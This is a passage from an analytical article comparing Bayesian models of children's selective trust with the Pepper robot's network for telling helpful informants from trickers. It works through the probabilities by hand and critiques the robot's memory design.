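In the third, by Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009), three adults pointed to one unfamiliar object to show what a new name meant, and a fourth adult pointed to another. Children sided with the majority. They could not check anyone's answer, but agreement is evidence. Eaves and Shafto show why with a simplified case. Three people choosing at random among three objects have a 1 in 9 chance of all picking the same one, and a 1 in 6,561 chance of doing so four times in a row. People who know the answer and want to help will agree every time. The argument fails if the three copy one another or share a misconception.

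For the fourth finding, Mascaro and Sperber had a puppet look under two cups and point to one. Four-year-olds always chose that cup. After the experimenter warned them that the puppet always told lies, about 77 per cent chose the other cup.

The correlation between the model's predictions and the children's choices was 0.82, so the model accounts for about two thirds of the variation (0.82 squared). That is a good fit, but Shafto and colleagues used more than one set of priors to get it. They searched for the best values using the experiments on accuracy and agreement, and set the priors for the teacher and the lying puppet by hand. They lowered the puppet's prior for helpfulness to 0.1. This is reasonable, as the children had just heard that it was a liar, but it means the modellers built in the effect of the warning rather than having the model predict it. When they chose the priors using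 only one of the two experiments, the overall correlation fell to 0.72 or 0.63, depending on which experiment.

### What changes between three and four

Three-year-olds followed the puppet whether or not the experimenter had called it a liar. Shafto and colleagues explain this by a change in what children assume about people by default. The prior for helpfulness that best fit three-year-olds was 0.9, compared with 0.6 for four-year-olds. With a prior of 0.9, the informant who was wrong three times out of three is 55 per cent likely to be deceptive if there were two options, and 26 per cent likely if there were four. A three-year-old with this assumption would put most naming errors down to ignorance.

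The younger children's prior is also stronger, so it takes more evidence to shift. In the full model, an informant has a general tendency to be helpful but can vary from one occasion to the next. The strength of a prior works like a number of past encounters. For example, a prior of 0.6 with a strength of 1 counts as 0.6 helpful acts and 0.4 unhelpful ones, while a prior of 0.9 with a strength of 3 counts as 2.7 helpful acts and 0.3 unhelpful ones.

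If a child knows that the informant has seen where the sticker is, each false pointing adds one unhelpful act to her count. After one trick, the four-year-old's estimated chance that the next pointing will be helpful falls to 0.6 ÷ 2, or 30 per cent, so she should start choosing the other box. The three-year-old's estimate falls to 68 per cent after one trick, 54 after two and 45 after three, so she should switch only after the third. Real three-year-olds seem to be slower still, since an adult who pointed to the empty cup on ten trials fooled them repeatedly.

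Shafto and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that three-year-olds may not understand the word "liar". To support their own account, they cite the finding that three-year-olds, unlike four-year-olds, trusted an accurate speaker no more than one who made only non-committal remarks. If children already expect everyone to be helpful, they have little to learn from seeing someone be right. But a child who notices only errors would behave the same way.

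The fitting procedure also favoured their explanation. They kept the three-year-olds' prior for knowledge at the four-year-olds' value and raised the strength of the priors to 3 in advance, so only the prior for helpfulness could vary. The fit therefore could not have shown that children's expectations about how much people know change between three and four.

Eaves and Shafto removed this restriction in their larger analysis, which covered 24 groups and conditions from 11 studies, with participants from eight months old to adulthood. For each condition, they tried 4,000 random combinations of four numbers (the prior and its strength for each trait) and kept the five that best matched the results. Using a statistical method that doesn't assume variables are related in a straight line, they found that beliefs about helpfulness depend on age, but beliefs about knowledge hardly do. The 18-month-olds'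 results fit a rigid belief that nearly everyone is helpful, and by five and a half the belief was less rigid and closer to neutral.

This is better evidence than the original fit, but it also has problems. Eaves and Shafto say that helpfulness stands out partly because they included studies designed to test children's understanding of deception. Some conditions also contribute only one percentage, which many combinations of four numbers could reproduce.

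A general assumption about people also does not easily explain why three-year-olds do better when the same kind of informant misleads them with a marker instead of a pointing finger. Eaves and Shafto accounted for this by giving the marker condition different priors for helpfulness. They suggest that pointing and speech make children expect help in a way that markers do not, but they urge caution because the comparison rests on one study. If they are right, children's trust in certain kinds of communication may weaken with age more than their general assumption about people does.

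The model failed on one result. Three adults recommended a soft, fluffy tool over a hard plastic one for crushing a cookie, and Asian-American children tended to go along with them. Eaves and Shafto welcome the failure because they think the children were trying not to look deviant and had not changed their minds about the tool. Eaves and Shafto may well be right, but their model becomes hard to refute if they can explain a misfit by motives the model doesn't cover.

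A fairer test would check a prediction about experience. If children start out expecting people to be helpful and learn that some are not, those who have met more unhelpful people should become selective earlier. Eaves and Shafto suggest comparing young children who have older siblings or go to day care with children who spend most of their time with their parents.

### Could children just be counting?

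A much simpler learner would keep a tally for each informant and ignore knowledge, belief and intention. One standard way to turn a tally into an expectation is to start everybody off with one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one:

expected accuracy = (right answers + 1) ÷ (all answers + 2)

A speaker who has been right four times out of four scores 5/6, and one who has been wrong all four times scores 1/6. A learner that divides its choices in proportion to these scores will side with the first speaker 83 per cent of the time. If one speaker was right 100 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, the figure is 71 per cent. If they were right 75 and 0 per cent of the time, it is 80 per cent. All three figures are within ten percentage points of what Pasquini and colleagues found in four-year-olds, so their experiment can't show that children reason about minds.

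The tally can also explain why a child might do the opposite of what an informant says. If an informant has been wrong three times out of three, her expected accuracy is 1/5, so when there are two boxes, the one she didn't choose is the better bet. Shafto and colleagues argue for their model by comparing it with models that include only knowledge or only helpfulness. In the knowledge-only model, the worst possible informant guesses, so a child never has a reason to reverse her advice. A result that rules out this model may still be compatible with the tally.

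To separate the two accounts, an experiment has to vary the reason for an informant's errors while keeping her record the same. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer in three two-box games without looking inside the boxes, then looks before the fourth. Since she could not have known the earlier answers, the model leaves her helpfulness at 0.6 and gives her a 60 per cent chance of being right in the fourth game. If she had looked every time, the simplified model would classify her as a deceiver and give her no chance of being right. The tally gives her a 20 per cent chance in both cases.

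Researchers have run several experiments of this kind, and most count against a pure tally, at least from age four:

| Experiment | What counting predicts | What children did |
|---|---|---|
| A puppet makes mistakes with or without having looked in the box (Robinson and Nurmsoo) | Equal trust afterwards | Trusted the puppet more if it had not looked |
| Two puppets are always right, one only with help (Einav and Robinson) | No preference | Four- and five-year-olds preferred the unaided puppet, three-year-olds had no preference |
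| An informant tries to trick others, but his information leads to a good outcome (Liu, Vanderbilt and Heyman) | No loss of trust | Trusted him less |
| An experimenter calls a puppet a liar before it has misled the child (Mascaro and Sperber) | No change | Four-year-olds reversed its advice, three-year-olds did not |
| A speaker misnames objects while wearing a blindfold, then takes it off | Distrust | Three- and four-year-olds distrusted her |

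Children behaved like counters only in the last experiment. Eaves and Shafto excluded an experiment by Nurmsoo and Robinson on what informants could see, because the model would have needed an extension to handle it. Their analysis therefore leaves out some of the evidence that could best distinguish the two accounts.

A sharper test would use two informants with the same record of errors in a two-box game, one who saw where the sticker was hidden each time and one who did not. Both would then watch the next hiding. A child who reasons about minds should follow the second informant and do the opposite of what the first advises, while a child who only counts errors should treat them alike. Robinson and Nurmsoo's experiment comes close, but the children had to judge what was in a box, so there was no opposite answer to choose. It therefore does not show whether they would reverse the advice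 of someone who had been wrong despite having the information needed to be right.

Children may use both methods. *The Development of Selective Trust* (Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018) proposes that they have a fast process that relies on simple cues and a slower one that reasons systematically. *Children's selective trust decisions*, a related experiment by Hermes, Behne and colleagues, suggests when children use each process. Preschoolers could choose sensibly between people who were good at different things, such as a strong person and a knowledgeable one. When one person was better than the other in a single respect, they preferred that person even for tasks where the skill was irrelevant. This is worse than keeping a careful tally, which would count each subject separately.

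*Knowledge matters* (Sobel and Kushnir, 2013) defends the opposing view, that children judge testimony by rational inference from what they already know about people and things. Children sometimes fall back on a cruder rule, but this doesn't refute the view, since someone who can do long division may still guess their share of a bill. These lapses do mean that no single calculation is likely to fit every choice a child makes.

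### A model without deceivers

Roboticists had considered theory of mind in formal terms before Shafto and colleagues published their model. Butterfield, Jenkins, Sobel and Schwertfeger (2009), in *Modeling aspects of theory of mind with Markov random fields*, used a different kind of diagram. A Markov random field joins variables with plain lines instead of arrows, and each line has a function that scores how well the values at its two ends fit together. One kind of function connects an agent's hidden state, such as a belief, to what others can observe of that agent. Another connects the hidden states of two agents. Multiplying the scores and scaling the results gives a probability for every combination of states:

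P(x, y) = (1/Z) × Π φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) × Π ψ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The hidden states are *x* and the observations are *y*. The function φ measures how well a state fits an observation, and ψ measures how well two agents' states fit each other. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. This model suits a group of robots and people who influence one another, because it doesn't require deciding which variable causes which.

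Butterfield and colleagues assumed that agents do not deceive. Eaves and Shafto list this model among those that treat trust as reasoning about both knowledge and intent, but it can do so only in part if none of its agents can intend to mislead. The mathematics does not require the assumption, because a function that gives a high score when a belief and a statement match could instead give a high score when they differ.

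The assumption that everyone is honest is reasonable for a team of robots with a common goal, but it fails in the sticker game. If everyone is honest, a false statement must come from a false belief. In the worked example, a learner whose prior for helpfulness is 1 can explain errors only by ignorance, however many it sees. It then ignores the tricker's advice when it should do the opposite of what the tricker says. Vinanzi and colleagues therefore needed a network that lets the robot represent an informant who believes one thing and says the opposite.

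## How does a robot learn to tell a helper from a tricker?

Patacchiola and Cangelosi designed such a network in 2016 and tried it in a simulated sticker game. Vinanzi and colleagues then built it into Pepper and had the robot play the game with people. The network has four variables. Each can be *a* or *b*, the two places where the sticker can be:

- the informant's belief about where the sticker is
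- the informant's statement, meaning the place she tells the robot to look
- the robot's belief about where the sticker is
- the robot's action, meaning the place where it looks

One arrow runs from the informant's belief to her statement, and another runs from the robot's belief to its action. A third runs from the informant's statement to the robot's action, and this is the only path by which advice influences the robot.

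Since no arrow leads to the robot's belief, advice can change what the robot does without changing what it believes. In the published results, the robot's belief stays at 0.5 for each place even after a trusted helper has told it where to look. This does no harm in the sticker game, where only the robot's choice of place counts. But if a visitor told a care robot built this way that a patient had taken her tablets, the robot might skip a dose while still believing there was only a 0.5 chance that she had taken them.

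Pepper has a separate network for every person it knows. The networks have the same arrows but different probabilities, so one person's tricks don't lower the robot's trust in anyone else.

### The three phases

In the familiarisation phase, Pepper takes pictures of the informant's face so that it can recognise her later. The two then play six rounds, with the sticker hidden three times at each of two places marked on a printed mat. The informant has been instructed either to help the robot in every round or to mislead it in every round. In this phase, the robot always looks where she says. After each round, it stores an episode, which records where the sticker was and what she suggested.

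In the decision phase, the informant sits down again, and Pepper recognises her face and retrieves her network. For a stranger, it builds a network from its memories of other people. The informant places the sticker and gives her advice. The robot works out the probability of each of its two actions, given that advice, and looks in the more probable place. It then adds the outcome to her record, so it keeps learning about her.

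In the belief-estimation phase, the robot looks at the table to see where the sticker is, then infers from this what the informant probably believes and would say. This step takes the place of the questions experimenters asked the children about the informants. According to Patacchiola, the children had to judge what the informant intended, what sort of person she was, and what she would do next, both in the same game and in a different situation. Pepper's calculation can predict only what she would do in the same game, because its network contains nothing except sticker positions.

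The robot's task also differs from the children's in ways that affect its difficulty. The children watched the informants advise other adults, while Pepper follows the bad advice itself. But the children had evidence that Pepper lacks. In the experiment that Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman (2011) reported in *The Development of Distrust*, the helpers were visibly happy to give correct advice and the trickers were visibly happy to give incorrect advice. In each round, Pepper learns only where the sticker was and where the informant said it was.

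### Deriving the robot's choices by hand

The robot fills in its probability tables by counting. If someone has chosen *a* on N<sub>a</sub> occasions and *b* on N<sub>b</sub> occasions, the estimated probability that she will choose *a* is:

P(a) = N<sub>a</sub> ÷ (N<sub>a</sub> + N<sub>b</sub>)

This method is called maximum-likelihood estimation, because it picks the probability that makes the observed choices most likely. It treats anything that hasn't happened yet as impossible, which is a drawback with only six trials. Patacchiola therefore started every count at one instead of zero, which gives the same formula as the tally described earlier, (right answers + 1) ÷ (all answers + 2).

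In three of the six trials, the helper knew the sticker was at *a* and said so. The estimated probability that she says *a* when she believes *a* is therefore (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 0.8. The estimated probability that she says *b* instead is 0.2, although she has never done it.

The table for the robot's own action has a row for every combination of its belief and her advice. With a helper, the two always agreed. In all three recorded cases where the sticker was at *a* and the helper said *a*, the robot looked in *a*, which again gives a probability of 0.8. The robot has no record of the sticker being at *b* when she said *a*, so both counts in that row are still at their starting value of one, and the probability of looking in *a* is 0.5.

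Now the helper points to *a*. The robot doesn't know where the sticker is, so it gives each row the same weight:

P(look in a | helper says a) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

The robot follows her advice. With a tricker, the row that stayed empty for the helper is the one that fills up. In three trials the sticker was at *b* and he said *a*, and the robot's record gives *b* as the action. Looking in *a* has therefore happened zero times out of three, and its probability is (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 0.2. He has never said *a* when the sticker really was at *a*, so that row stays at 0.5:

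P(look in a | tricker says a) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35

That leaves 0.65 for *b*, so the robot looks there and finds the sticker.

The calculation gives 0.35 only if Pepper records where it should have looked, rather than where it actually looked. During familiarisation, Pepper looked wherever the tricker told it to, so it looked in the wrong place all six times. If it had recorded those actions, the calculation would give 0.65 for *a*, and Pepper would keep following him.

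### Deriving the informant's belief

For the estimation phase, suppose that the robot sees the sticker at *a*. It sets its own belief and action to *a* and considers how well each possible statement by the informant fits with them. For a helper, the fit is 0.8 if she says *a* and 0.5 if she says *b*. She gave both answers equally often during familiarisation, so the robot has no other reason to expect one more than the other:

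P(helper would say a) = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62

The probability that she believes *a* is 0.8 if she says *a* and 0.2 if she says *b*. Weighting these by the probabilities that she says *a* (0.62) and *b* (0.38) gives an overall probability of 0.57 that she believes *a*.

For a tricker, the two fits are swapped. The robot expects him to say *a* with probability 0.5 ÷ 1.3, or 0.38, and *b* with probability 0.62. Since he usually says the opposite of what he believes, he probably believes *a* if he says *b*. The probability that he believes *a* is 0.38 × 0.2 + 0.62 × 0.8, which is again 0.57. The robot therefore thinks it more likely than not that he knows where the sticker is and would say it was somewhere else.

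Vinanzi and colleagues write that the robot gives *b* the higher probability as the tricker's belief, but their table gives 0.57 for *a*. Patacchiola's table and text agree with that figure, as does the arithmetic, so the sentence is almost certainly an error. The error matters because someone who believes and says that the sticker is at *b* when it is at *a* is honestly mistaken. As the text is worded, the robot would have taken the tricker for a sincere but confused person.

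The table below gives the published results for the mature version of the robot, described so far, and for the immature version.

| Probability | Helper, either version | Tricker, mature robot | Tricker, immature robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told *a*: the robot looks in *a* | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Told *a*: the informant believes *a* | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Sticker seen at *a*: the informant would say *a* | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
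| Sticker seen at *a*: the informant believes *a* | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The bottom row is the same throughout. The helper and the tricker both place the sticker themselves and know where it is, so it makes sense that the robot estimates the same beliefs for both. It distinguishes them only by its prediction of what each would say.

Patacchiola says that starting the counts at one does not significantly affect the results, which is true of the robot's choices but not of the probabilities. If every count had started at two, the 0.8 would have been 0.71 and the helper's 0.65 would have been 0.61. Because there were so few trials, the published probabilities depend almost as much on the starting count as on the informant.

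### What the robot has learned about a person

More trials would push the 0.8 towards 1, but the row that never occurs would stay at 0.5. The robot's probability of following even a perfect helper therefore cannot rise above 0.75 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5). When Vinanzi and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 episodes of each kind, they also found limits of 0.75 for a helper and 0.25 for a tricker.

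The calculation extends to people who are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Suppose that an informant has pointed to *a* several times before, and that she was right *r* times and wrong *w* times. If the robot records these episodes by the same rule, the probability that it follows her when she points to *a* again is:

P(follow) = ½ + ½ × [1 ÷ (w + 2) − 1 ÷ (r + 2)]

With three right and none wrong, this gives 0.65, and with none right and three wrong, 0.35. The result is above one half whenever *r* is larger than *w*, so the robot follows people who have been right more often than wrong and does the opposite of what the others say. Vinanzi and colleagues likewise remark that the robot's attitude to a person reverses when her bad advice outnumbers her good advice.

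Patacchiola suggests that the network can handle partly reliable informants, since someone who always tells the truth will get a higher probability than someone who sometimes cheats. The formula partly confirms this, as someone who was right three times and wrong once gets 0.57, below the perfect helper's 0.65. But if she keeps up the same rate, her figure sinks to 0.53 after forty trials and 0.503 after four hundred, while a plain tally would settle near her true accuracy of 75 per cent. The robot would still follow her, because her figure is above one half, but the probability no longer measures how far it should trust her. This happens because the network stores what the robot should do for each combination of sticker position and advice, not how often she is right. With enough examples, what the robot should do becomes certain, however reliable she is.

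The network also keeps separate counts for the two places. If a tricker has only ever said *a*, the robot learns to look in *b* when he says *a*, but has learned nothing about what to do when he says *b*. A child who thought "he's a tricker" would carry the lesson over at once. In the model by Shafto and colleagues, the variable for helpfulness does this job. Pepper's network has no such variable, and the experiment hides the gap because each informant uses both places equally often. (In the part of the program that deals with strangers, Vinanzi and colleagues add a mirror image of each remembered episode, which closes the gap there.)

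The informant's belief plays no part in the robot's choice. Her belief can affect the robot's action only through her statement, which the robot has already heard when it chooses. The calculations of 0.65 and 0.35 use no numbers from the table that links her belief to what she says. Deleting the belief variable from the network would not change where Pepper looks.

The variable for the informant's belief could in principle help the robot tell trickery from honest error, as Vinanzi and colleagues claim it does. But whenever advice turns out to be misleading, the mature robot records that the informant believed the opposite of what she said. This rule is safe in this game because the informant has just placed the sticker herself. If she had guessed, or if someone had moved the sticker without her knowing, the robot would still record her as a deceiver.

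Other designs include information about what a person could see. *Review of Theory of Mind and Robotics* describes two networks, intended for modelling child development, in which a person's belief depends on the state of the world and on whether she could see it. A robot with this information could record that she didn't look, without judging her honesty. Robinson and Nurmsoo's puppet experiment suggests that preschoolers do something similar.

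### Why the immature robot falls for the trick

The immature robot uses the same network and counting method as the mature one, but it records misleading advice differently. Vinanzi and colleagues have it store a belief that matches the informant's statement, as if she had meant what she said. They write that the resulting wrong data distort its later reasoning, and they treat its failure against the tricker as matching that of the younger children.

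The obvious objection is that the designers built in the immature robot's failure to recognise deception, because its program records deception as honesty. The robot's immaturity doesn't come from its experience, and it can mature only if someone changes the setting.

The published figures strengthen the objection. If the robot misrecorded only the tricker's belief, as the description says, the probability of its looking in *a* would still be 0.35, because the calculation of its choice doesn't use that belief. The robot would treat the tricker as honest but consistently mistaken, look in the other place and find the sticker. The published probability is 0.65, so something else in the record must be wrong too.

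Trying the possible records in turn shows that, if the robot treats all six trials alike, only one kind of record reproduces all the immature robot's figures. In that record, the robot's own belief and action also match the tricker's statement, as though the sticker had been where he pointed. This makes the tricker's record identical to a helper's, which is why the "helper" and "tricker, immature robot" columns of the table are the same. The robot is wrong about what was in the tricker's mind, and its record also contradicts its own camera, which showed it an empty place on the mat six times.

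This is hard to accept as an account of three-year-olds. In the arrow experiment from *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, they learned to avoid the marked place, so they must have noticed that it was empty. Even if they thought they had misunderstood the arrow, as *The pragmatic role of trust* suggests, they must have noticed where the sticker was. The children who kept believing the adult's words presumably noticed this too. They therefore seem to have trouble using what they have seen against what a person has told them, and nothing in the network corresponds to this difficulty.

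The immature robot also never becomes suspicious, however much experience it has. It records every trick as good advice, so its trust in the tricker rises with each one, from 0.65 after six trials towards a limit of 0.75. Children do grow out of their credulity, and this way of recording tricks can't explain how.

Patacchiola anticipates part of this criticism. He acknowledges that he built the bias into the familiarisation phase. He argues that psychologists have documented the bias well but do not yet understand its mechanism, and that explaining its origin was outside the scope of his work. That is a fair limit for an engineer to set, because a robot that reasons correctly about trickers is useful however children come to do it. But his reply doesn't justify the comparison with children, which depends on the immature robot failing for roughly the same reason as young children.

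A small change would have let the network test a real developmental hypothesis. The younger robot could record everything correctly but start with four imaginary episodes of good advice for each place, representing a life among mostly helpful adults. After the six familiarisation trials with a tricker, who has misled it three times about each place, the formula gives ½ + ½ × (1/5 − 1/6), or 0.52, so the robot still follows him. After two more tricks about each place, it would stop. This robot would fail where three-year-olds fail, without misrecording any beliefs. Unlike the published version, it would also predict that enough tricks will end the failure. Shafto and colleagues had already explained the age difference similarly in 2012, with a strong prior for helpfulness.

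### How good is the match with children?

Vinanzi and colleagues say their robot's results match the children's, with one setting for children under five and another for those over five. The robot's choices do match the children's in direction. The mature robot accepts the helper's advice and rejects the tricker's, while the immature robot accepts both.

Patacchiola reports that children's trust fell sharply between the ages of three and four but not between four and five, and that only the five-year-olds trusted helpers significantly more than trickers. The preference among these 30 children was modest, at about 0.43 standard deviations (calculated from t = 2.34). The robot is more consistent than they were because it always looks in the more probable place, so it chooses correctly every time with a familiar helper or tricker.

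Neither setting behaves like the four-year-olds, who could tell the liars from the truthful adults but still often took the liars' advice. The network cannot reproduce this because, as long as each informant has used both places equally often, the same comparison between two rows of the robot's action table determines both whether it expects someone to mislead it and whether it goes against that person's advice. A robot that predicts a lie therefore also avoids being fooled. A model of four-year-olds would need a further step that can fail between predicting what someone will say and acting on the prediction.

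Using a physical robot adds less evidence than one might expect. Pepper's results match the tables from Patacchiola's simulation in every digit. The informants followed fixed instructions and the figures depend only on the counts, so anyone could have calculated Pepper's results in advance. The match does indicate that Pepper didn't mishear an answer or miss a sticker with the helper and the tricker in the table, since either mistake would have changed a count.

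The work of Vinanzi and colleagues has some value for engineers. A real robot can fail at recognising a face, fetching the right person's record, understanding spoken advice or finding a sticker on a table, and they got all these steps to work together. They also showed that six encounters can be enough for a robot to use a tricker's lies to find the sticker. The work provides much weaker evidence about child development. The robot was built on a single theory, that immature children misread the speaker's belief, so its choices could not have counted against that theory.

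### Robots that learn to attribute beliefs

Other robots share Pepper's difficulty. In *Transferring Adaptive Theory of Mind to social robots*, Bianco and Ognibene (2019) criticize robots' heavy reliance on prewired knowledge to understand people. One robot they cite could tell a human partner about things the partner had missed, but its programmers had given it several guesses in advance about where an object might be when it was out of sight. Bianco and Ognibene want robots to acquire beliefs and infer intentions for themselves, so that they can cope with people and places their designers did not foresee.

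Later work from the groups behind the Pepper experiment includes Thrive, a system by Patacchiola and others that learned the names of objects from a reliable and an unreliable informant. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes it. *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2023), also from these groups, addresses people with false beliefs, whom the 2019 network handles worst.

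In *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation* (2022), Bianco and Ognibene, who are outside those groups, make the most direct attempt to remove the hand-set step. Other people's beliefs are invisible, so nobody can give a robot examples of them to learn from. A robot does have access to its own beliefs, so they let it watch itself at work, use those beliefs as the correct answers, and then apply what it has learned to others.

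Bianco and Ognibene tested the idea in a simulated world, an 11-by-11 grid with walls. An agent looks for a target but can see only the 5-by-5 area around it, so it has to keep track of where the target might be. The grid also contains three decoys that look identical to the target. A separate neural network receives up to five of the agent's past steps and predicts which object the agent is heading for. The researchers trained one version of this network to predict the agent's target and movements, and another to predict its beliefs as well.

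Learning to predict beliefs helped slightly overall. After training on 25 maps, the version that did so picked the right target 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.6 per cent for the version that didn't. The gain was larger when the agent couldn't yet see its target and was acting on belief alone. In that condition, with 15 training maps, the figures were 58 and 51 per cent, while guessing among the four objects would give 25 per cent. With only five maps, the version that learned to predict beliefs did slightly worse overall. Bianco and Ognibene think that predicting beliefs usefully constrains what the network learns, and that this matters less once it has plenty of examples.

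This learner had to work out for itself how to interpret each action, which is an advance on the rule in Pepper's program. But the agents it watched had no reason to mislead anyone. They always went where they believed the target was, so their actions were a reliable guide to their beliefs.

It isn't clear that a robot could learn to recognize trickers by observing itself. A robot that had only ever told the truth would learn from its own example that speakers say what they believe. When it met a tricker, it would presumably assume he believed what he said. Vinanzi and colleagues describe the same misreading in their immature robot, though this robot would have learned it. To recognize trickers, it might need practice at deceiving, or it might find that explaining repeated errors as lies predicts people's behavior better than explaining them as mistakes. The Hai||om children mistrusted their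 rivals without trying to deceive them, which is slight evidence that practice isn't necessary.

Such a robot would be hard to compare formally with Pepper at present because, as Mao and colleagues point out, research on machine theory of mind has no standard set of tasks. For example, a robot that has learned to predict where an agent will walk can't be scored on the same scale as one that has learned which of two places to search. The sticker game could provide a common score if researchers added informants who had not seen where the sticker went. A robot that had learned to read beliefs should not treat these informants' errors as deception, whereas Pepper's mature setting would.

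## How does past experience shape trust in strangers and in people who change?

Pepper has played no earlier rounds with a stranger, so Vinanzi and colleagues gave it a way to form a first impression from how other people have treated it. They added an episodic memory, which stores particular past events, in this case earlier rounds of the sticker game. When somebody new sits down, the robot assembles a substitute record for her from rounds it played with others, then builds her network from that record as it would from a real one.

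The design followed three guidelines: memories should fade with time, their details should blur as more memories accumulate, and shocks such as betrayals should be harder to forget than ordinary events.

### Building a record for someone new

The robot first gives every remembered episode an importance score:

v = |I − H| ÷ (Δt + 1)

*I* is the information in the episode, −log₂ P, where P is the proportion of such episodes in that person's record. Rarer episodes carry more information. *H* is the entropy of the record, which is the average information per episode. Δt is the number of time steps since the episode. An episode therefore scores highly if it is recent and carries much more or much less information than usual for that person.

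The score determines how many copies of the episode go into a pool:

| Importance score | Copies in the pool |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.005 | 0 (forgotten) |
| Above 0.005, up to 0.3 | 1 |
| Above 0.3, up to 0.6 | 2 |
| Above 0.6, up to 1 | 3 |

Vinanzi and colleagues chose these thresholds after looking at the scores the robot produced with five informants, who were helpful 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 per cent of the time. Most scores fell below 0.3.

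The robot then draws five episodes from the pool by systematic resampling, a kind of weighted random sampling. The idea comes from particle filters, which mobile robots use to locate themselves. For each episode drawn, the robot adds its mirror image. For example, if the informant correctly said the sticker was on the left, the robot adds an episode in which she correctly said it was on the right. This keeps the stranger's network from favouring one side of the table, so it reflects only how honest people have been.

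Vinanzi and colleagues say that too few episodes would make the robot gullible and too many would make it stubborn. They settled on ten in total, partly because the average entropy of the resulting networks had a local minimum there. But the averages they compared all lie between about 1.918 and 1.936 bits, so the minimum is little reason to prefer ten to eight or twelve.

### Nine truths and one lie

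Suppose an informant has told the robot the truth nine times and lied once. The entropy of her record is 0.469 bits. The lie carries 3.32 bits of information and each truth carries 0.152. The robot takes the absolute difference between each of these values and the entropy, which is 2.85 for the lie and 0.317 for a truth, and divides it by the elapsed time plus one.

The formula is supposed to give values between 0 and 1, but a lie scores 2.85 in the time step when it is told and 1.43 one step later. The published thresholds stop at 1, but presumably the robot makes three copies of episodes that score higher too.

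The next table shows what happens as the memories age, assuming for simplicity that all ten are equally old.

| Steps since the episodes | Score of the lie | Copies of the lie | Score of each truth | Copies of each truth | Lies as a share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.713 | 3 | 0.079 | 1 | 25% |
| 8 | 0.317 | 2 | 0.035 | 1 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.056 | 1 | 0.006 | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.028 | 1 | 0.003 | 0 | 100% |
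| 570 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | Nothing left |

The robot forgets the truths after about 63 steps and the lie after about 570. For about 500 steps in between, it remembers only the lie, even though the person was honest nine times out of ten. If it had met no one else, it would treat the next stranger as a habitual liar. The designers wanted the robot to remember betrayals longer than ordinary events, and it does, but the cut-off at 0.005 erases the truths instead of just giving them less weight than the lie, which leaves the robot with a false record of the past.

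Removing the cut-off and drawing episodes in proportion to their scores would not fix this. The scores of the nine truths add up to the score of the lie, so a person who was honest 90 per cent of the time would look honest half the time. A simpler rule would let every memory fade at the same rate, whatever its content, and so preserve the proportion of truths to lies.

The formula also treats good and bad surprises alike. If a tricker tells the truth once in ten rounds, the robot remembers that one honest answer for as long as it would remember a friend's lie.

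An informant who never varies causes a different problem. If she has always told the truth, each truth carries no information and the entropy is also zero, so all her episodes score zero and the robot should forget them at once. The scores are still zero if the two sides of the table count as different kinds of event and she used both equally often, because each episode then carries one bit and the entropy is one bit. Taken literally, the formula leaves a robot that has met only honest people with no memories to draw on.

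### Eight past informants

In the published simulation, the program doesn't behave like this, so it must depart from the formula somewhere. Vinanzi and colleagues had a simulated robot with the mature setting meet eight informants, each consistently a helper or a tricker, and varied the mix from all helpers to all trickers. For each mix, they generated 100 networks for strangers and measured how trusting the networks were.

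Their measure, the trust factor, starts from the probability *p* the robot assigns to the stranger pointing to the right place. They rescale it so that 0.25 becomes −1 and 0.75 becomes +1, so T = 4p − 2. A positive value means the robot will follow the stranger's advice, and a negative value means it will do the opposite.

| Past informants | Average trust factor | Standard deviation | Average expected from five random memories |
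|---|---|---|---|
| 8 helpers | 0.526 | 0 | 0.526 |
| 6 helpers, 2 trickers | 0.191 | 0.227 | 0.22 |
| 4 helpers, 4 trickers | −0.007 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 2 helpers, 6 trickers | −0.24 | 0.188 | −0.22 |
| 8 trickers | −0.526 | 0 | −0.526 |

Readers can check the top figure, 0.526, by hand. After eight helpers, every memory the robot draws is a truth, so the stranger's record consists of five truths about each place. With the counts starting at one, as before, the 0.8 that Pepper reached after six real rounds becomes (5 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or 0.857. The probability that the stranger will point to the right place is then 0.857 ÷ (0.857 + 0.5), or 0.632, which gives a trust factor of 4 × 0.632 − 2, or about 0.53. Even unlimited truths would only bring *p* to 0.667 and the trust factor to 0.67, so 0.526 is fairly close to the maximum.

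The last column gives the averages for a much simpler program, which picks five memories at random, mirrors them and ignores importance. Its results are close to the published ones in every row, as expected, because each of the eight informants always behaved the same way and none betrayed the robot. The simulation therefore shows that a robot can apply its average experience to strangers, but it doesn't test the design's distinctive idea that surprising events should count for more.

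Because the robot draws only five memories, its trust in a stranger also depends a good deal on luck. If it has met six helpers and two trickers, about one random draw in ten contains more lies than truths. Two robots with identical histories could therefore treat the same stranger in opposite ways.

The robot's first impression of a stranger is made of ten episodes, so it changes slowly. After the robot has met eight trickers, an honest stranger has to be right six times about each place before the robot follows her advice there, and until then it mostly looks in the wrong place. After it has met eight helpers, a tricker can lie five times about each place before the robot stops following his advice, because it has in effect credited him with ten honest answers that other people gave.

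Vinanzi and colleagues write that this behaviour "mimics exactly" a stage of infancy described by Erik Erikson, in which children up to about two learn from the quality of their care whether the world is a safe place. The resemblance is loose, because Erikson was writing about whether adults meet a baby's needs, which is little guide to whether they tell the truth. The comparison also involved no children. A better test would be to compare children who have and haven't met many unhelpful people, as Eaves and Shafto suggest, because Pepper's algorithm also predicts that the first group will be warier of strangers.

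### When someone the robot knows starts to lie

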